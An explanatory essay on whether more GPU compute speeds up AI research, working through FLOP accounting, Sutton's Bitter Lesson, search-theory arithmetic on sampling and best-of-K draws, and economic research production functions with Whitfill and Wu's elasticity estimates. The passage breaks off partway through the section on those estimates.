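# Does more computing power speed up AI research? Search spaces, GPU spending and the limits of datacentres and electricity

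## The claim that more GPUs mean faster AI research

An AI model is a neural network, a very large collection of adjustable numbers called parameters. In training, a computer adjusts these parameters against examples until the network gives useful answers, which takes an enormous amount of calculation. The industry uses the word compute for calculation as a resource, whether available or already used. Much of it comes from graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that Nvidia and its rivals first designed to draw video-game images. Companies now buy so many GPUs that capital expenditure on AI, which covers chips, buildings and power equipment, is approaching $1 trillion a year, according to Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the industry's use of compute.

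Many people in and around the industry believe that this spending determines how fast AI research moves, and that the company with the most GPUs will therefore find the next improvement first. There is a reasonable argument for this belief, based on the number of possible designs. Anyone who designs a model has to choose an architecture (the arrangement of the network's parts), a training method and a mixture of data, and each of these involves many smaller choices. The set of all possible designs is called the search space. Twenty choices with five options each produce about 95 trillion designs.

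Theory rarely predicts which network designs will work. In *Neural Architecture Discovery via Autonomous Evolution*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) built an automated system that designs network architectures. They describe a vast space of possible designs, in which the best one depends on the task and the constraints. According to them, the only way to measure a design's quality is to train it from scratch and run it through benchmarks, which are standard tests. Because training takes compute, a laboratory with twice as much can test twice as many designs in a month. If the share of good designs stays the same, it will also find twice as many good ones.

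Testing also takes more compute than it might seem to, because a change that improves a small model may do nothing for a large one. Epoch AI gives the need to check whether an algorithm scales as one reason experiments use so much compute. This need most affects the companies with the most capable models. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) points out that these companies face many plausible directions at once and must pay for experiments to learn which ones work at full size, while a follower can often copy the answer.

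The boldest version of the argument also removes the human researcher. Xu and colleagues write of their system that "allocating more compute translates reliably into more discoveries". The first version of their paper, *AlphaGo Moment for Model Architecture Discovery*, announced a "scaling law for scientific discovery", but the current abstract no longer includes that phrase.

Whether more GPUs would speed up AI research depends on how common good ideas are and how easily experts can recognise them. If plausible ideas are plentiful and most of them fail, testing is the slow part of research and more GPUs will speed it up. But extra GPUs will sit idle if good ideas are rare and an expert can usually recognise one before running it. Epoch AI describes laboratories with little compute that try to out-think their richer rivals, and cites the Chinese company DeepSeek, whose researchers devised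 methods that do the same work with less hardware.

### What a GPU does, and how engineers count compute

Almost all the work inside a neural network is matrix multiplication, which means multiplying one grid of numbers by another and adding up the products. Most of these products do not depend on each other, so a chip with many small calculators working side by side finishes far sooner than a chip with a few fast ones. *How to Think About GPUs for LLM Scaling* (2026), a set of notes on a textbook about training large models, describes a GPU as a group of cores that specialise in matrix multiplication, connected to fast memory. *Why AI Chips Matter*, a paper from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, defines "AI chips" to include GPUs, reprogrammable chips and chips designed only for AI. People discussing AI spending often use "GPUs" to mean all of these.

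The unit of compute is the FLOP, short for floating-point operation: one addition or one multiplication of two decimal numbers. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, a guide to the institute's database of models, explains how to count them. Each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition whenever the network reads a token, which is a word or a piece of a word, so a forward pass through the network costs about two FLOP per parameter. Training adds a backward pass, in which the computer works out how to adjust each parameter, and the backward pass costs twice as much as the forward one. That makes six FLOP per parameter per token. The European Commission (2025), in the annex to its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models*, gives developers the same rule as a formula:

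C ≈ 6 × P × D

where C is training compute, P the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. For a model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion training tokens it gives about 7.5 × 10²² FLOP.

Companies pay for time on chips, however, and so they often count in GPU-hours, one GPU-hour being one GPU running for one hour. The Commission's annex has a formula for converting this into FLOP as well:

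C = N × L × H × U

Here N is the number of chips, L their running time in seconds, H the peak speed of one chip in FLOP per second, and U the utilisation, the fraction of peak speed that the chip achieves. In one of the Commission's worked examples, a language model took 370,000 GPU-hours on Nvidia's H100. With a peak of 989 trillion FLOP per second and a utilisation of 50%, the total is about 6.5 × 10²³ FLOP, or nearly 1.8 × 10¹⁸ for each GPU-hour. In an example from Epoch AI, an older image model used 2,500 days of a single V100, an earlier Nvidia chip, at 30% utilisation. Each GPU-hour yielded about 1.35 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, about a thirteenth as much. GPU-hours are therefore a poor measure of computation unless one also knows the chip and its utilisation.

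Epoch AI puts typical utilisation in large training runs at 30–50%, since chips spend part of their time waiting for data from memory or from other chips. Utilisation is lower in research, and Denain and Wu mention gaps between runs, failed jobs and debugging, which take up GPU-hours without producing much calculation. The exploratory stage of Xu and colleagues' study gives some idea of the size of the loss. It took about 10,000 GPU-hours for 1,773 experiments, or between five and six GPU-hours each. Each experiment trained a network of 20 million parameters on a billion tokens. By the six-FLOP rule, that takes about 1.2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, which an H100 running at half its peak speed would complete in about four minutes. A slower chip and the roughness of the rule may explain part of the difference. The rest presumably went on evaluation, compiling, failed runs and code not tuned for speed.

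### Where an AI company's compute goes

Research usually starts with small experiments to rule out bad ideas, then tests the remaining ones in larger experiments. Experiment compute covers both. Xu and colleagues followed this pattern on a modest scale. After the runs at 20 million parameters, they retrained about 150 candidates at 340 million, then scaled five designs up to 1.3 billion parameters and 15 billion tokens. By the six-FLOP rule, one of the largest runs uses about as much compute as a thousand of the smallest.

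The final training run, which comes after the experiments, is the single large run that produces the model meant for release. In its work on OpenAI's spending, Epoch AI separates this run from the earlier "derisking runs", in which engineers test the recipe before committing to it. Denain and Wu list other research costs, including models that a company trains but never releases and the generation of synthetic data, which is training material that another model writes.

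Sources differ on what counts as training compute, so two figures reported in good faith for the same model can differ. The Commission includes the compute used to generate private synthetic data, even for samples the developer discards. Denain and Wu leave synthetic data outside the final training run. Both exclude exploratory research, which in the Commission's wording improves a model "only through lessons learnt by humans".

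Running a trained model also takes compute, known as inference compute. Inference compute is used to serve customers, such as people asking a chatbot questions, and to run research agents, which are AI systems that propose ideas, write code, launch experiments and read the results. A research agent uses both inference compute for its own reasoning and experiment compute for the runs it starts.

All these uses compete for the same chips. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI has committed to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, which has to cover all of them. A GPU that is serving customers can't test an architecture at the same time, though the revenue it generates may fund next year's experiments.

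### "The Bitter Lesson"

People who hold that compute drives AI often cite *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), a two-page essay by Rich Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, where programs learn by trial and reward. Sutton looked back over seventy years of AI research and concluded that general methods that use computation eventually outperform other methods by a large margin.

His evidence comes from four fields. Most chess researchers had tried to build human understanding of the game into their programs, but the program that defeated Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive, deep search through possible moves. Twenty years later, search also succeeded in Go, combined with learning from self-play. In a speech-recognition competition of the 1970s, statistical methods that did far more calculation beat methods that drew on knowledge of words, phonemes and the human vocal tract. In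 computer vision, neural networks similarly displaced hand-designed detectors of edges and shapes.

Sutton's explanation is that the price of computation keeps falling exponentially, but researchers plan each project as if the amount available to them were fixed. That makes it sensible to build human knowledge into their systems, and this helps for a while. Over a period only slightly longer than the typical project, however, far more computation becomes available, and the methods that can use it overtake the others. He names search and learning as the two methods that seem to scale without limit.

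In Sutton's essay, "search" means something a program does while solving a problem, such as looking ahead through chess moves, not a laboratory's search through possible designs for the program. The success of deep search in chess does not imply that the people who wrote chess programs would have found better ones sooner with more computers. Sutton does not estimate how fast research goes or what would speed it up. He attributes progress to a fall in computing prices that reaches everyone, and does not discuss what happens when one company buys ten times as many chips as a rival in the same year. He also writes that success came when computation grew plentiful "and a means was found to put it to good use", so it also depended on somebody finding the means.

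The essay comes closest to the modern claim near its end, where Sutton asks for AI agents "that can discover like we can" and wants the methods, rather than people, to do the searching. Supporters of automated research could read this as an endorsement, but Sutton himself has been more cautious. In *Richard Sutton*, a podcast interview of September 2025, Dwarkesh Patel asked him whether the lesson would still hold in a future with millions of AI researchers whose number grows with compute. Sutton doubted that the question made sense, and called the lesson "an empirical observation about a particular period in history" that need not apply to the next seventy years. He also would not say outright that today's language models are an example of it. They use massive computation, but they also take in much human knowledge through their training text, and he expects systems that learn from their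 own experience to overtake them.

### Bigger models and better methods

"Faster progress" can mean getting better models by scaling up existing methods, or finding better methods. A company with more chips can use a method it already has to train a larger model or train on more data. The result will usually be better, since models trained with more compute perform better, as Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* notes, citing research on scaling. Algorithmic progress is an improvement in method that gives the same performance for less compute, or better performance for the same compute. It requires somebody to have an idea and a person or agent to test it.

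Training compute and research methods have improved together for most of the past decade, which makes their effects hard to separate from outside. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI increased training compute around a hundredfold with each whole-numbered generation of its GPT models, while its researchers were also improving their methods. GPT-5 was an exception. It used less training compute than GPT-4.5, an earlier OpenAI model, so an increase in training compute cannot explain why GPT-5 was the better product.

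The claim that more GPUs speed up AI research is about how quickly researchers find better methods. The steady rise of spending and test scores together doesn't establish this, because larger training runs alone might account for much of the rise in scores. A large training run can even slow the search for better methods while it lasts, because it occupies chips that would otherwise run experiments.

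### From dollars to better models

If money is to speed up AI research in the way that the claim describes, four things have to happen in order:

dollars → working chips → experiments → discoveries → better models

Some of the gain can be lost at each arrow. Suppose, for illustration, that a given percentage increase on the left of each arrow produces only 80% of that increase on the right. Over four arrows the losses multiply, leaving 0.8⁴, or about 41%, of the original percentage increase. Ten times the money would then bring 10 to the power 0.41, or about 2.6 times, the improvement. If an increase on the left of any one arrow had no effect on the right, the extra money would produce no progress, even if nothing were lost at the other three. Delays add up instead of multiplying, so a two-year wait for electricity holds up every later step by two years.

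Each arrow calls for different evidence. Factory output, construction and grid connections determine how many dollars become working chips and how soon, and the records of chipmakers, builders and utilities help to measure this. Managers decide how many of those chips run experiments, and company accounts are the best guide to their decisions. The arrow from experiments to discoveries is the most disputed of the four. Evidence on it comes from search theory, economic models, trials that give research agents different amounts of compute, the history of past discoveries, and researchers' testimony about what holds them back. For the last arrow, one can compare companies and years to see whether those with more compute improved faster, though any such comparison also picks up the effect of training bigger models.

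## Search theory: how the size of a search space becomes a need for compute

The crudest way to search a set of designs is to test every one. Suppose a designer faces twenty yes-or-no choices. Each choice doubles the number of designs, so there are 2²⁰, or about 1.05 million. If each test takes one GPU-hour, a company with 100,000 GPUs can test them all in about ten and a half hours. Forty choices give about 1.1 trillion designs, which would take the same company about 1,250 years to test.

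Buying more GPUs barely helps when every choice doubles the number of possible designs. Ten times as many GPUs can test ten times as many designs in the same period, but that covers only log₂ 10, or about 3.3, extra choices. Extra GPUs help even less when each choice has more options. At one GPU-hour per design, testing every combination of twenty choices with five options each would keep 100,000 GPUs busy for about 109,000 years.

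Researchers can find good designs without testing every one, because they can stop as soon as they have one that is good enough. If they had to test them all, no company could buy enough chips. The size of a search space therefore doesn't by itself justify buying more GPUs.

### Sampling at random

How long that takes depends on how common good designs are. Let p be the share of designs that are good, and suppose the researcher picks designs at random. One test misses with probability 1 − p, so T independent tests all miss with probability (1 − p)ᵀ. The chance of at least one hit is therefore

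P(hit) = 1 − (1 − p)ᵀ

Setting this to 95% and solving for T gives

T = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p)

which is close to 3/p when p is small. If 5% of designs are good, 59 tests are enough. If 1% are good it takes 299, and if one in a million is good it takes about 3 million. The total number of designs does not appear in the formula. With p at 1%, the researcher needs 299 tests whether the space holds a million designs or a trillion, and a company with 100,000 GPUs would finish in an hour with more than 99,000 of them idle.

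In *Random Search for Hyper-Parameter Optimization*, Bergstra and Bengio (2012) used this formula in a simulation and also tried random search on real neural networks. The networks were small and sorted simple images, such as handwritten digits. Each had seven hyperparameters, which are settings fixed before training begins, such as the learning rate (how far each training step moves the parameters). Earlier researchers had tuned the same networks by grid search, which tests every combination of a few values for each setting. Their grid searches averaged 100 trials, and random search matched or beat their results with eight.

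Grids do badly because they use most of their trials to vary settings that hardly matter. *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) gives the example of 60 trials and six settings. A grid can test only about two values per setting, since even that takes 2⁶ = 64 trials, while 60 random trials test 60 different values of every setting. If only one of the six matters, random search tests thirty times as many values of it. Bergstra and Bengio estimated that between one and four of their seven settings mattered for any one set of images. The learning rate always mattered, but which others did varied between sets, so nobody could have designed the right grid in advance.

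Size therefore comes back into the calculation, but only through the choices that matter. Suppose that a design is good only if it falls in the right half of the range on each of m important settings, so that p is 2⁻ᵐ. *Hyperparameter Optimization in Machine Learning* (2024), a survey of the field, gives the corresponding formula for 95% confidence:

T ≥ log 0.05 / log(1 − 2⁻ᵐ)

Four important settings need 47 trials, ten need about 3,070 and twenty need more than 3 million. Adding any number of unimportant settings does not increase the number of trials needed.

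Running more trials can also make a larger space worth searching. When Bergstra and Bengio added several ways of preparing the images before training, random search needed 32 trials instead of eight to beat the grids consistently, because many of the new options hurt performance. But with 64 trials or more, it found better networks than it had in the smaller space. A researcher who could run only eight trials would have done better to search the smaller space.

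### The best of many tries

When a laboratory tests designs at random, the best design it finds improves much more slowly than the number of tests grows. The number of good designs it finds grows in proportion to the number of tests, but the laboratory wants the best design it can get and has little use for a second one that does the same job as the first.

Suppose that the quality of designs follows a normal distribution, the bell curve that describes people's heights. Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues (2024), in *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function*, give a formula for the expected best of n draws, measured in standard deviations above the average:

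E(best) ≈ (0.2069 × ln(ln n) + 0.942)⁴

The expected best result is about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean for 100 tests, 3.9 for 10,000 and 4.9 for a million. An older approximation by Chen and Tyler (1999) agrees to within about 0.03. Going from 100 tests to 1,000 raises the expected best by about 0.74 standard deviations. Going from one million to ten million raises it by only about 0.43, although this step takes ten thousand times as much compute.

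If exceptional designs are more common than the bell curve allows, the best result grows faster, as a power of the number of designs tested. In a Pareto distribution, which economists use for wealth and the sizes of cities, the chance that a draw exceeds x is x^(−β), where a smaller β makes extreme values more common. The best of K draws should be roughly the value that one draw in K exceeds, so K × x^(−β) ≈ 1 and x ≈ K^(1/β). With β equal to 2, testing a hundred times as many designs gives a result ten times as good.

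In *Recipes and Economic Growth*, Jones (2022) works out how the best draw grows for a range of distributions. The table shows some of his results alongside an example calculation of the typical improvement when the number of tests rises from 10,000 to a million.

| Distribution of quality | Growth of the best with K tests | Improvement from 10,000 to 1,000,000 tests |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform (every value up to a ceiling equally likely) | approaches the ceiling | almost none |
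| Normal, measured from its average | √(log K) | 1.27 times |
| Exponential | log K | 1.5 times |
| Lognormal, with a spread of 1 | exp(√(log K)) | 2.8 times |
| Pareto, with β = 2 | √K | 10 times |

These differences come only from the upper tail of the distribution, which contains the rare, very good designs. A company that spends a hundred times as much on experiments could get a design that is a quarter better or one that is ten times better, and it couldn't predict which from the number of possible designs.

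Jones also proves that, for nearly any tail, the chance that the next draw beats the best of K independent draws so far is about 1/K. He gives the example of temperature records in Palo Alto. If the climate has no trend, the chance that today is the hottest day yet, after K days of measurements, is one in K.

Buying chips therefore raises the rate at which a company breaks its own records only temporarily. Suppose a laboratory runs 1,000 tests a day. After 100 days it has run 100,000, so each new test has a 1 in 100,000 chance of setting a record, and the laboratory can expect 0.01 records a day. A rival with ten times the GPUs runs 10,000 tests a day and has run a million over the same period, so it can also expect 0.01 records a day. The rival's best design is better, by an amount that depends on the tail of the distribution, but the rival doesn't improve on it any more often. If the smaller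 laboratory now increases its GPUs tenfold, its rate jumps to 0.1 records a day, then falls back to 0.01 over the next 90 days as its total number of tests grows.

### Kortum, Weitzman and Jones on the search for ideas

Economists worked on this problem long before anyone applied it to AI. They wanted to explain why the number of researchers in the United States had risen sharply for forty years while the number of patents stayed roughly constant and productivity kept growing at a steady rate. Kortum (1997), in *Research, Patenting, and Technological Change*, explained these trends by treating research as random draws from a distribution of possible production techniques. Only a technique better than the existing ones earns a patent, and finding one becomes harder as the draws accumulate, so a steady flow of patents requires an ever larger research effort.

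For productivity to grow steadily with a constant number of patents a year, each patent must on average improve on the technique it replaces by the same percentage. Kortum showed in an earlier version of the work, *A Model of Research, Patenting, and Productivity Growth* (1994), that this requires the further assumption of a Pareto distribution. Productivity then grows at the growth rate of total draws divided by β. If we treat AI experiments as draws, this result is fairly encouraging for companies that keep spending more. If the total number of experiments doubles every year and β is 4, the best design improves by about 19% a year. If a company runs the same number of experiments every year, the percentage improvement shrinks each year.

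Kortum's model assumes that the distribution of undiscovered techniques never changes, that researchers cannot direct their search towards the most promising products, and that one discovery does not help with later ones. Kortum made the last assumption for simplicity and suggested relaxing it by letting a success create general knowledge that shifts the whole distribution. AI research plausibly works this way at times, since a better architecture gives every later experiment a better starting point. More compute early on could then be worth more than the best-of-K calculation implies.

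Weitzman (1998), in *Recombinant Growth*, observed that new ideas are often combinations of old ones. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) repeats his example of Edison's plan for electric lighting, which combined Edison's light bulb with the existing idea of a network for distributing gas. Combinations multiply so fast that the supply of possible ideas soon stops being a constraint. In Weitzman's model, the limit on growth is the ability to process possible ideas into usable ones.

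Weitzman's argument could support a need for more GPUs, since a training run is one way of processing an idea. It applies just as well to a shortage of people who can understand the idea, write the code and interpret the outcome, all of which are also needed to turn an idea into something usable. *Bridging Distant Ideas* describes AI as a help in finding promising connections between distant fields. An AI system used this way would improve the choice of what to test and could reduce the number of tests.

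Jones combined the two approaches. In his model, each idea is a recipe that either includes or leaves out each of N ingredients, which gives 2ᴺ recipes, and the quality of each recipe is an independent draw. If N grows exponentially, the number of recipes grows so fast that even a thin-tailed distribution, such as the normal or the exponential, yields steady exponential growth, so the model doesn't need Kortum's Pareto tail.

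Somebody has to evaluate all those recipes, and each added ingredient doubles their number. Jones concedes that this might seem impossible, but argues that people can reject most combinations at a glance. He repeats a remark attributed to the economist George Akerlof, that most combinations are like chicken ice cream, and notes that chess grandmasters often find the best move after examining only a tiny fraction of the possible lines of play. Whatever its merits for the economy as a whole, this answer is little help to a laboratory that relies on GPUs to evaluate recipes. If every recipe needs a training run, forty ingredients require about a trillion runs. Researchers can achieve Jones's explosive growth only if they can reject nearly all the bad ideas without running them.

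### What shortens a search

The no-free-lunch theorem seems to rule out any such shortcut. David Wolpert and William Macready showed in the 1990s that, averaged over all possible problems, all search methods perform equally well, provided they never test the same design twice. Suppose, for example, that there are four designs, each good or bad, and that all sixteen possible patterns are equally likely. After three tests, two patterns remain, and the fourth design is good in one and bad in the other. The first three results therefore contain no information about the fourth, so no method can use them to predict it.

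The theorem averages over every conceivable pattern, and almost all of those are pure noise, in which a tiny change to a design can change its score by any amount. If AI research were like this, only compute would matter, but real design problems have structure. Similar designs usually get similar scores, and Bergstra and Bengio found that a few settings matter far more than the rest. *Practical recommendations for gradient-based training of deep architectures* (2012) says more generally that a search can avoid needing an exponential amount of computation if the problem has some structure to exploit. A researcher still has to know or discover what that structure is.

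Prior knowledge can reduce the compute a search needs. Settling one yes-or-no choice correctly before any test halves the space, which in an exhaustive search is worth as much as doubling the number of GPUs. An expert who can settle ten such choices cuts the work by a factor of 1,024. In random sampling, narrowing the field so that one design in a hundred is good, rather than one in a million, reduces the tests needed for a 95% chance of finding a good design from about 3 million to 299. Few companies could get the same gain by buying GPUs, because they would need about 10,000 times as many. But a confident expert can also exclude the best designs by mistake.

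A search space can contain a lot of knowledge before the search begins. Bergstra and Bengio compared random search with experts who had tuned networks with 32 settings by a mixture of judgement and grid search. Random search matched the experts on four of seven sets of images and beat them on one, but it drew from the same space of settings that the experts had used. *Hyperparameter Optimization in Machine Learning* makes a similar observation about automated searches for network architectures. Random search does surprisingly well in them, perhaps because years of work on a few standard tests have produced well-tuned search spaces.

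Researchers can also use earlier results to guide the search. In Bayesian optimisation, a program fits a statistical model to the results so far, uses it to predict the scores of untested designs, and tests one that looks likely to improve on the best. *Hyper-Parameter Optimization* (2020), a review of such methods, reports that random search generally takes more time and compute than guided search. *Bayesian Optimization in a Billion Dimensions via Random Embeddings* (2013) shows that guided search can work with an enormous number of settings if only a few of them matter.

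More compute also helps with tuning hyper-parameters. According to *Algorithms for Hyper-Parameter Optimization*, people traditionally did this tuning, and they do it efficiently when only a few trials are possible. Once clusters and GPUs allowed more trials, algorithms found better results. But a method that uses each result to choose the next test has to run its tests one after another. Twenty such tests take twenty times as long as one, however many GPUs are available, whereas random tests can all run at once.

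Stopping bad runs early saves compute, even if the laboratory gets no better at choosing what to test. Suppose it has 1,000 designs, each needing 100 GPU-hours of training, or 100,000 in total. If it checks every run after ten hours and stops the worst 900, it spends 10,000 GPU-hours on the first stage and 9,000 on finishing the rest, less than a fifth of the original total. It will lose some good designs that start slowly. Even if it loses 30% of the good ones, it still finds about 3.7 times as many per GPU-hour as it would by finishing every run.

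Testing designs at small size before scaling up follows the same logic and can save far more compute. If one large run uses as much compute as a thousand small ones, roughly the ratio in Xu and colleagues' study, a laboratory can test 1,000 designs at small size and the best five at large size with the compute of six large runs instead of 1,000. This works only if the results of small runs predict those of large ones.

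### What lengthens a search

The value of small-scale tests depends on how well they predict full-scale quality. Suppose small-scale scores and full-scale quality both follow normal distributions, with a correlation of r, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no relation. If a laboratory picks the design with the best small-scale score, that design's expected full-scale lead over the average is r times what perfectly reliable tests would give. With perfect agreement, the winner of 1,000 tests is expected to be about 3.2 standard deviations above average. With a correlation of 0.5, the expected lead is only 1.6, which a laboratory could have reached with about twelve perfectly reliable tests. Raising the correlation to 0.9 makes the same 1,000 tests worth about 340 reliable ones, so improving the small-scale test can be a better use of money than buying a larger cluster.

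Noise causes a similar problem. Two training runs of the same design can give different scores because they start from different random numbers, and a small test set adds more randomness. Bergstra and Bengio found that they became less sure which trial was best as they compared more of them. They describe a hypothetical trial that scores an ordinary 77% on the images used to choose a winner and a lucky 80% on the final test. In a larger comparison, other trials score just as well on the first set of images, and the estimate for the winner falls to about 76%.

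The usual remedy for noisy results is to repeat each test, which uses compute without adding any designs. If the noise is as large as the real differences between designs, a laboratory with a budget of 1,000 runs should find a design about 2.3 standard deviations above average by testing 1,000 designs once each. Testing 250 designs four times each raises that figure to about 2.5. Detecting a gain half as large takes four times as many runs, so a field that has already found its large improvements will need more compute for each further one, even if good ideas are no rarer.

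Interactions between choices also lengthen a search. If forty yes-or-no choices each had a separate effect, a researcher could find the best design with 41 runs, one for a standard design and one for each change to it. If the effect of one choice can depend on another, testing every pair takes another 780 runs. Testing every group of three takes 9,880 more. If any combination might matter, the total is back to 1.1 trillion runs. Nobody knows in general where AI research falls in this range, and the answer surely differs between, say, the learning rate and the mixture of data.

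The strongest argument for very large clusters is that some ideas show their worth only at large scale. Early stopping and small-scale tests discard these ideas, so a laboratory can find them only with full-sized runs. Suppose again that one idea in a hundred is good, so that 299 tests give 95% confidence of a hit. If each test takes one GPU-hour, almost any university could afford the search. If each takes a million GPU-hours, the search takes about 125 days on 100,000 GPUs and 34 years on 1,000. A smaller laboratory could not catch up by running its tests more cleverly, because it can't run enough full-sized ones. The evidence for how often this happens has to come from the historical record, which includes methods that failed at small scale and worked at large scale.

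### The tail of the distribution of ideas

Researchers need an estimate of the distribution of ideas before they can use search theory to calculate a need for compute. For a narrow problem, they can estimate it by running random trials and recording how the best score rises with the number of trials. Bergstra and Bengio did this for each of their sets of images. On plain handwritten digits, four or eight trials often did as well as many more, which suggests that between an eighth and a quarter of all settings gave close to the best performance. On rotated digits with photographs behind them, the best score still varied considerably after 16 or 32 trials, a sign that good settings were rarer. However, these were settings of a known method, and the distribution of new methods may be quite different.

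The answer also depends on how researchers measure quality. A score out of 100 has a ceiling, so the tail of its distribution must end. Algorithmic progress measured by the compute it saves has no such ceiling, and percentage savings multiply when methods are combined. If the saving is lognormal, meaning that its logarithm follows a normal distribution, the gain from a hundred times as many tests is 2.8 times in the table above, compared with 1.27 times for a normal distribution.

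Jones looked to patents for evidence of the shape of the tail. Under Kortum's Pareto model, the number of patents a year should stay constant while the economy grows steadily. US inventors did receive about 40,000 patents in each of the years Kortum cited, 1915, 1950 and 1985. But in 2019 the US patent office granted 390,000, including 186,000 of US origin. The annual number of "breakthrough" patents, which other researchers had identified by analysing patent text, rose more than twentyfold over the century. Jones concludes that the evidence favours a thin tail, in which each new idea is a small improvement and growth needs more and more of them. He acknowledges that changes in the law may have altered what a patent represents. His data also cover leather and railways as well as computing.

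A laboratory could do better by using the scores of all its own experiments, including the failures, but it would still have trouble because the distributions in the table differ most in their rarest results. After 1,000 experiments, it would have only about ten results in the top 1% from which to estimate the tail, and the return on its next 100,000 GPUs depends on even rarer results.

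## Economic models: whether compute or researchers set the pace

Search theory counts experiments but leaves out the thinking work that goes into them. Economists include that work by using a production function, a formula that gives the output for any quantity of each input, here compute and thinking work. With a production function for AI research, they can calculate how much faster a company would improve its methods if it bought ten times as many GPUs without hiring anyone.

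### The research production function

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, write the function as

dA/dt = θ × A^φ × F(K, L)^λ

Here A is the quality of a company's algorithms, and dA/dt is how fast it rises. K is experiment compute, L is thinking work, F combines the two into a single quantity of research effort, and θ is a constant that sets the scale. One way to measure A is by the training needed to reach a fixed result. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that the training time needed to match GPT-2, a language model OpenAI released in 2019, fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. By that measure, A rose 700-fold.

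The exponent φ describes how past discoveries affect the next one. If φ is 1, a given research effort improves algorithms by the same percentage every year. If φ is less than 1, each further percentage improvement takes more effort, which economists describe as ideas getting harder to find. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) mentions two easy gains that AI researchers could make only once: removing duplicated text from training data, and correcting the balance between a model's size and the amount of data. According to Cunningham and colleagues, φ is well below 1 in industries from agriculture to semiconductors, and historical studies of software and AI also put it below 1.

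The exponent λ represents the penalty for working in parallel. If λ is 1, there is no penalty. If it is less than 1, doubling the research effort less than doubles the speed of progress.

### Ten times the compute with the same researchers

Most of the disagreement is about F. Economists usually give it a form with a constant elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily one input can replace the other:

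F(K, L) = [γ × K^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ) × L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

The number γ, between 0 and 1, is the weight on compute. When σ is 0, compute and researchers work only in fixed proportions, so compute beyond that proportion adds nothing. When σ is 1, the formula reduces to the Cobb-Douglas function, K^γ × L^(1−γ), and a 1% increase in compute always adds γ% to research effort. When σ is very large, effort is close to γK + (1−γ)L, and a company could do research with compute alone. Economists call the inputs complements if σ is below 1 and substitutes if it is above 1.

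Suppose for now that λ is 1, and that a company starts with one unit of each input, so that F is 1, then multiplies its compute by ten. In the Cobb-Douglas case, research speeds up by 10^0.5, or 3.2 times, if γ is 0.5. It speeds up 2.7 times if γ is 0.43, a value implied by some researchers' guesses about losing compute. If σ is 0.5 and the weights are equal, research speeds up by 1/(0.5/10 + 0.5), or 1.8 times. Even unlimited compute could then at most double the speed of research, because the compute term shrinks to zero and leaves 1/0.5.

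| Elasticity σ (equal weights) | 10 times the compute | 100 times the compute | Unlimited compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | no gain | no gain | no gain |
| 0.5 | 1.8 times | 2.0 times | 2 times |
| 0.83 | 2.8 times | 6.0 times | 32 times |
| 1 | 3.2 times | 10 times | no ceiling |
| 2 | 4.3 times | 30 times | no ceiling |

Buying ten times as much compute gives similar results for any σ between 0.83 and 2, so a company planning its next cluster may not need to know σ precisely. The differences become enormous only when one input grows by many orders of magnitude and the other does not.

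If ideas get harder to find, the gain in speed is also temporary. Suppose φ is 0, so that a given effort adds the same absolute amount to A every year, and a company is on course to double A this year. With constant effort, A rises from 1 to 5 over four years and is then growing at 20% a year. If the company instead buys enough GPUs to make research 3.2 times as fast, A reaches 13.8 after four years and is then growing at 23% a year. The company's algorithms are 2.8 times as good as they would otherwise have been, but they are improving at almost the same percentage rate.

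As in Kortum's model, steady growth requires ever more research effort. Cunningham and colleagues assume for their calculations that algorithmic efficiency triples each year and that research effort, which includes staff and chips, has also been tripling. Under those assumptions, AI companies have had to triple their research effort every year to keep efficiency growing at the same rate.

### Whitfill and Wu's two estimates

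Whitfill and Wu tried to measure σ from how companies responded to changing prices. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay over the period they studied. A company that can easily replace researchers with compute should respond by moving its budget towards compute, while a company that needs the two in fixed proportions should keep the same amount of compute per person. If companies minimise their costs, the formula for F implies that

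ln(K/L) = σ × ln(wage / price of compute) + a constant

If wages rise by 1% relative to the price of compute, compute per worker should rise by about σ%. When σ is 1, the budget split stays the same, and when σ is higher, compute's share grows.

Whitfill and Wu's data cover OpenAI, Google's DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, with 27 observations, each for one company in one year. Staff numbers come from the business database PitchBook, which does not separate researchers from other employees. Wages come from the published accounts of DeepMind and OpenAI where these exist, and otherwise from job advertisements and salary websites. For the price of compute, Whitfill and Wu used rental rates for the GPUs each company was probably using. They had no yearly figures for experiment compute. According to a news report, OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training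 compute in 2024, so they assumed the same ratio for every company in every year.

The first estimate of σ was 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34, which makes compute and researchers strong substitutes. If the two are weighted equally, ten times the compute would then make research 4.6 times as fast. The estimate is high because, as compute got cheaper, companies bought so much more of it that its share of spending rose.

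Whitfill and Wu then changed one assumption. Perhaps researchers need experiments close in size to the models that the company is about to release, rather than compute as such. In that case the input is the number of such experiments, E:

E = x × (experiment compute / training compute)

The factor x accounts for how much can be learned from smaller runs. If an experiment at a thousandth of full size is good enough, x is 1,000. Replacing K with E lowered the estimate of σ to −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that compute and researchers are needed in fixed proportions, like lorries and drivers.

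The answer reverses because a full-sized experiment became more expensive while compute became cheaper. Suppose the price of compute falls to a tenth and the training run grows a thousandfold. A full-sized experiment then costs a hundred times as much. Companies spent a growing share of their money on compute, as one would expect if researchers needed these experiments. If researchers could easily have done without them, companies would have spent the money on people instead.

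In the second model, a company that buys enough GPUs to make both its experiment compute and its final training run ten times larger does not speed up its research, because E does not change. If it expands only its experiment compute, E rises tenfold, but with σ near zero the extra experiments are useful only if there are researchers to plan and interpret them.

The contrast between the two models survives most of the checks that Whitfill and Wu made:

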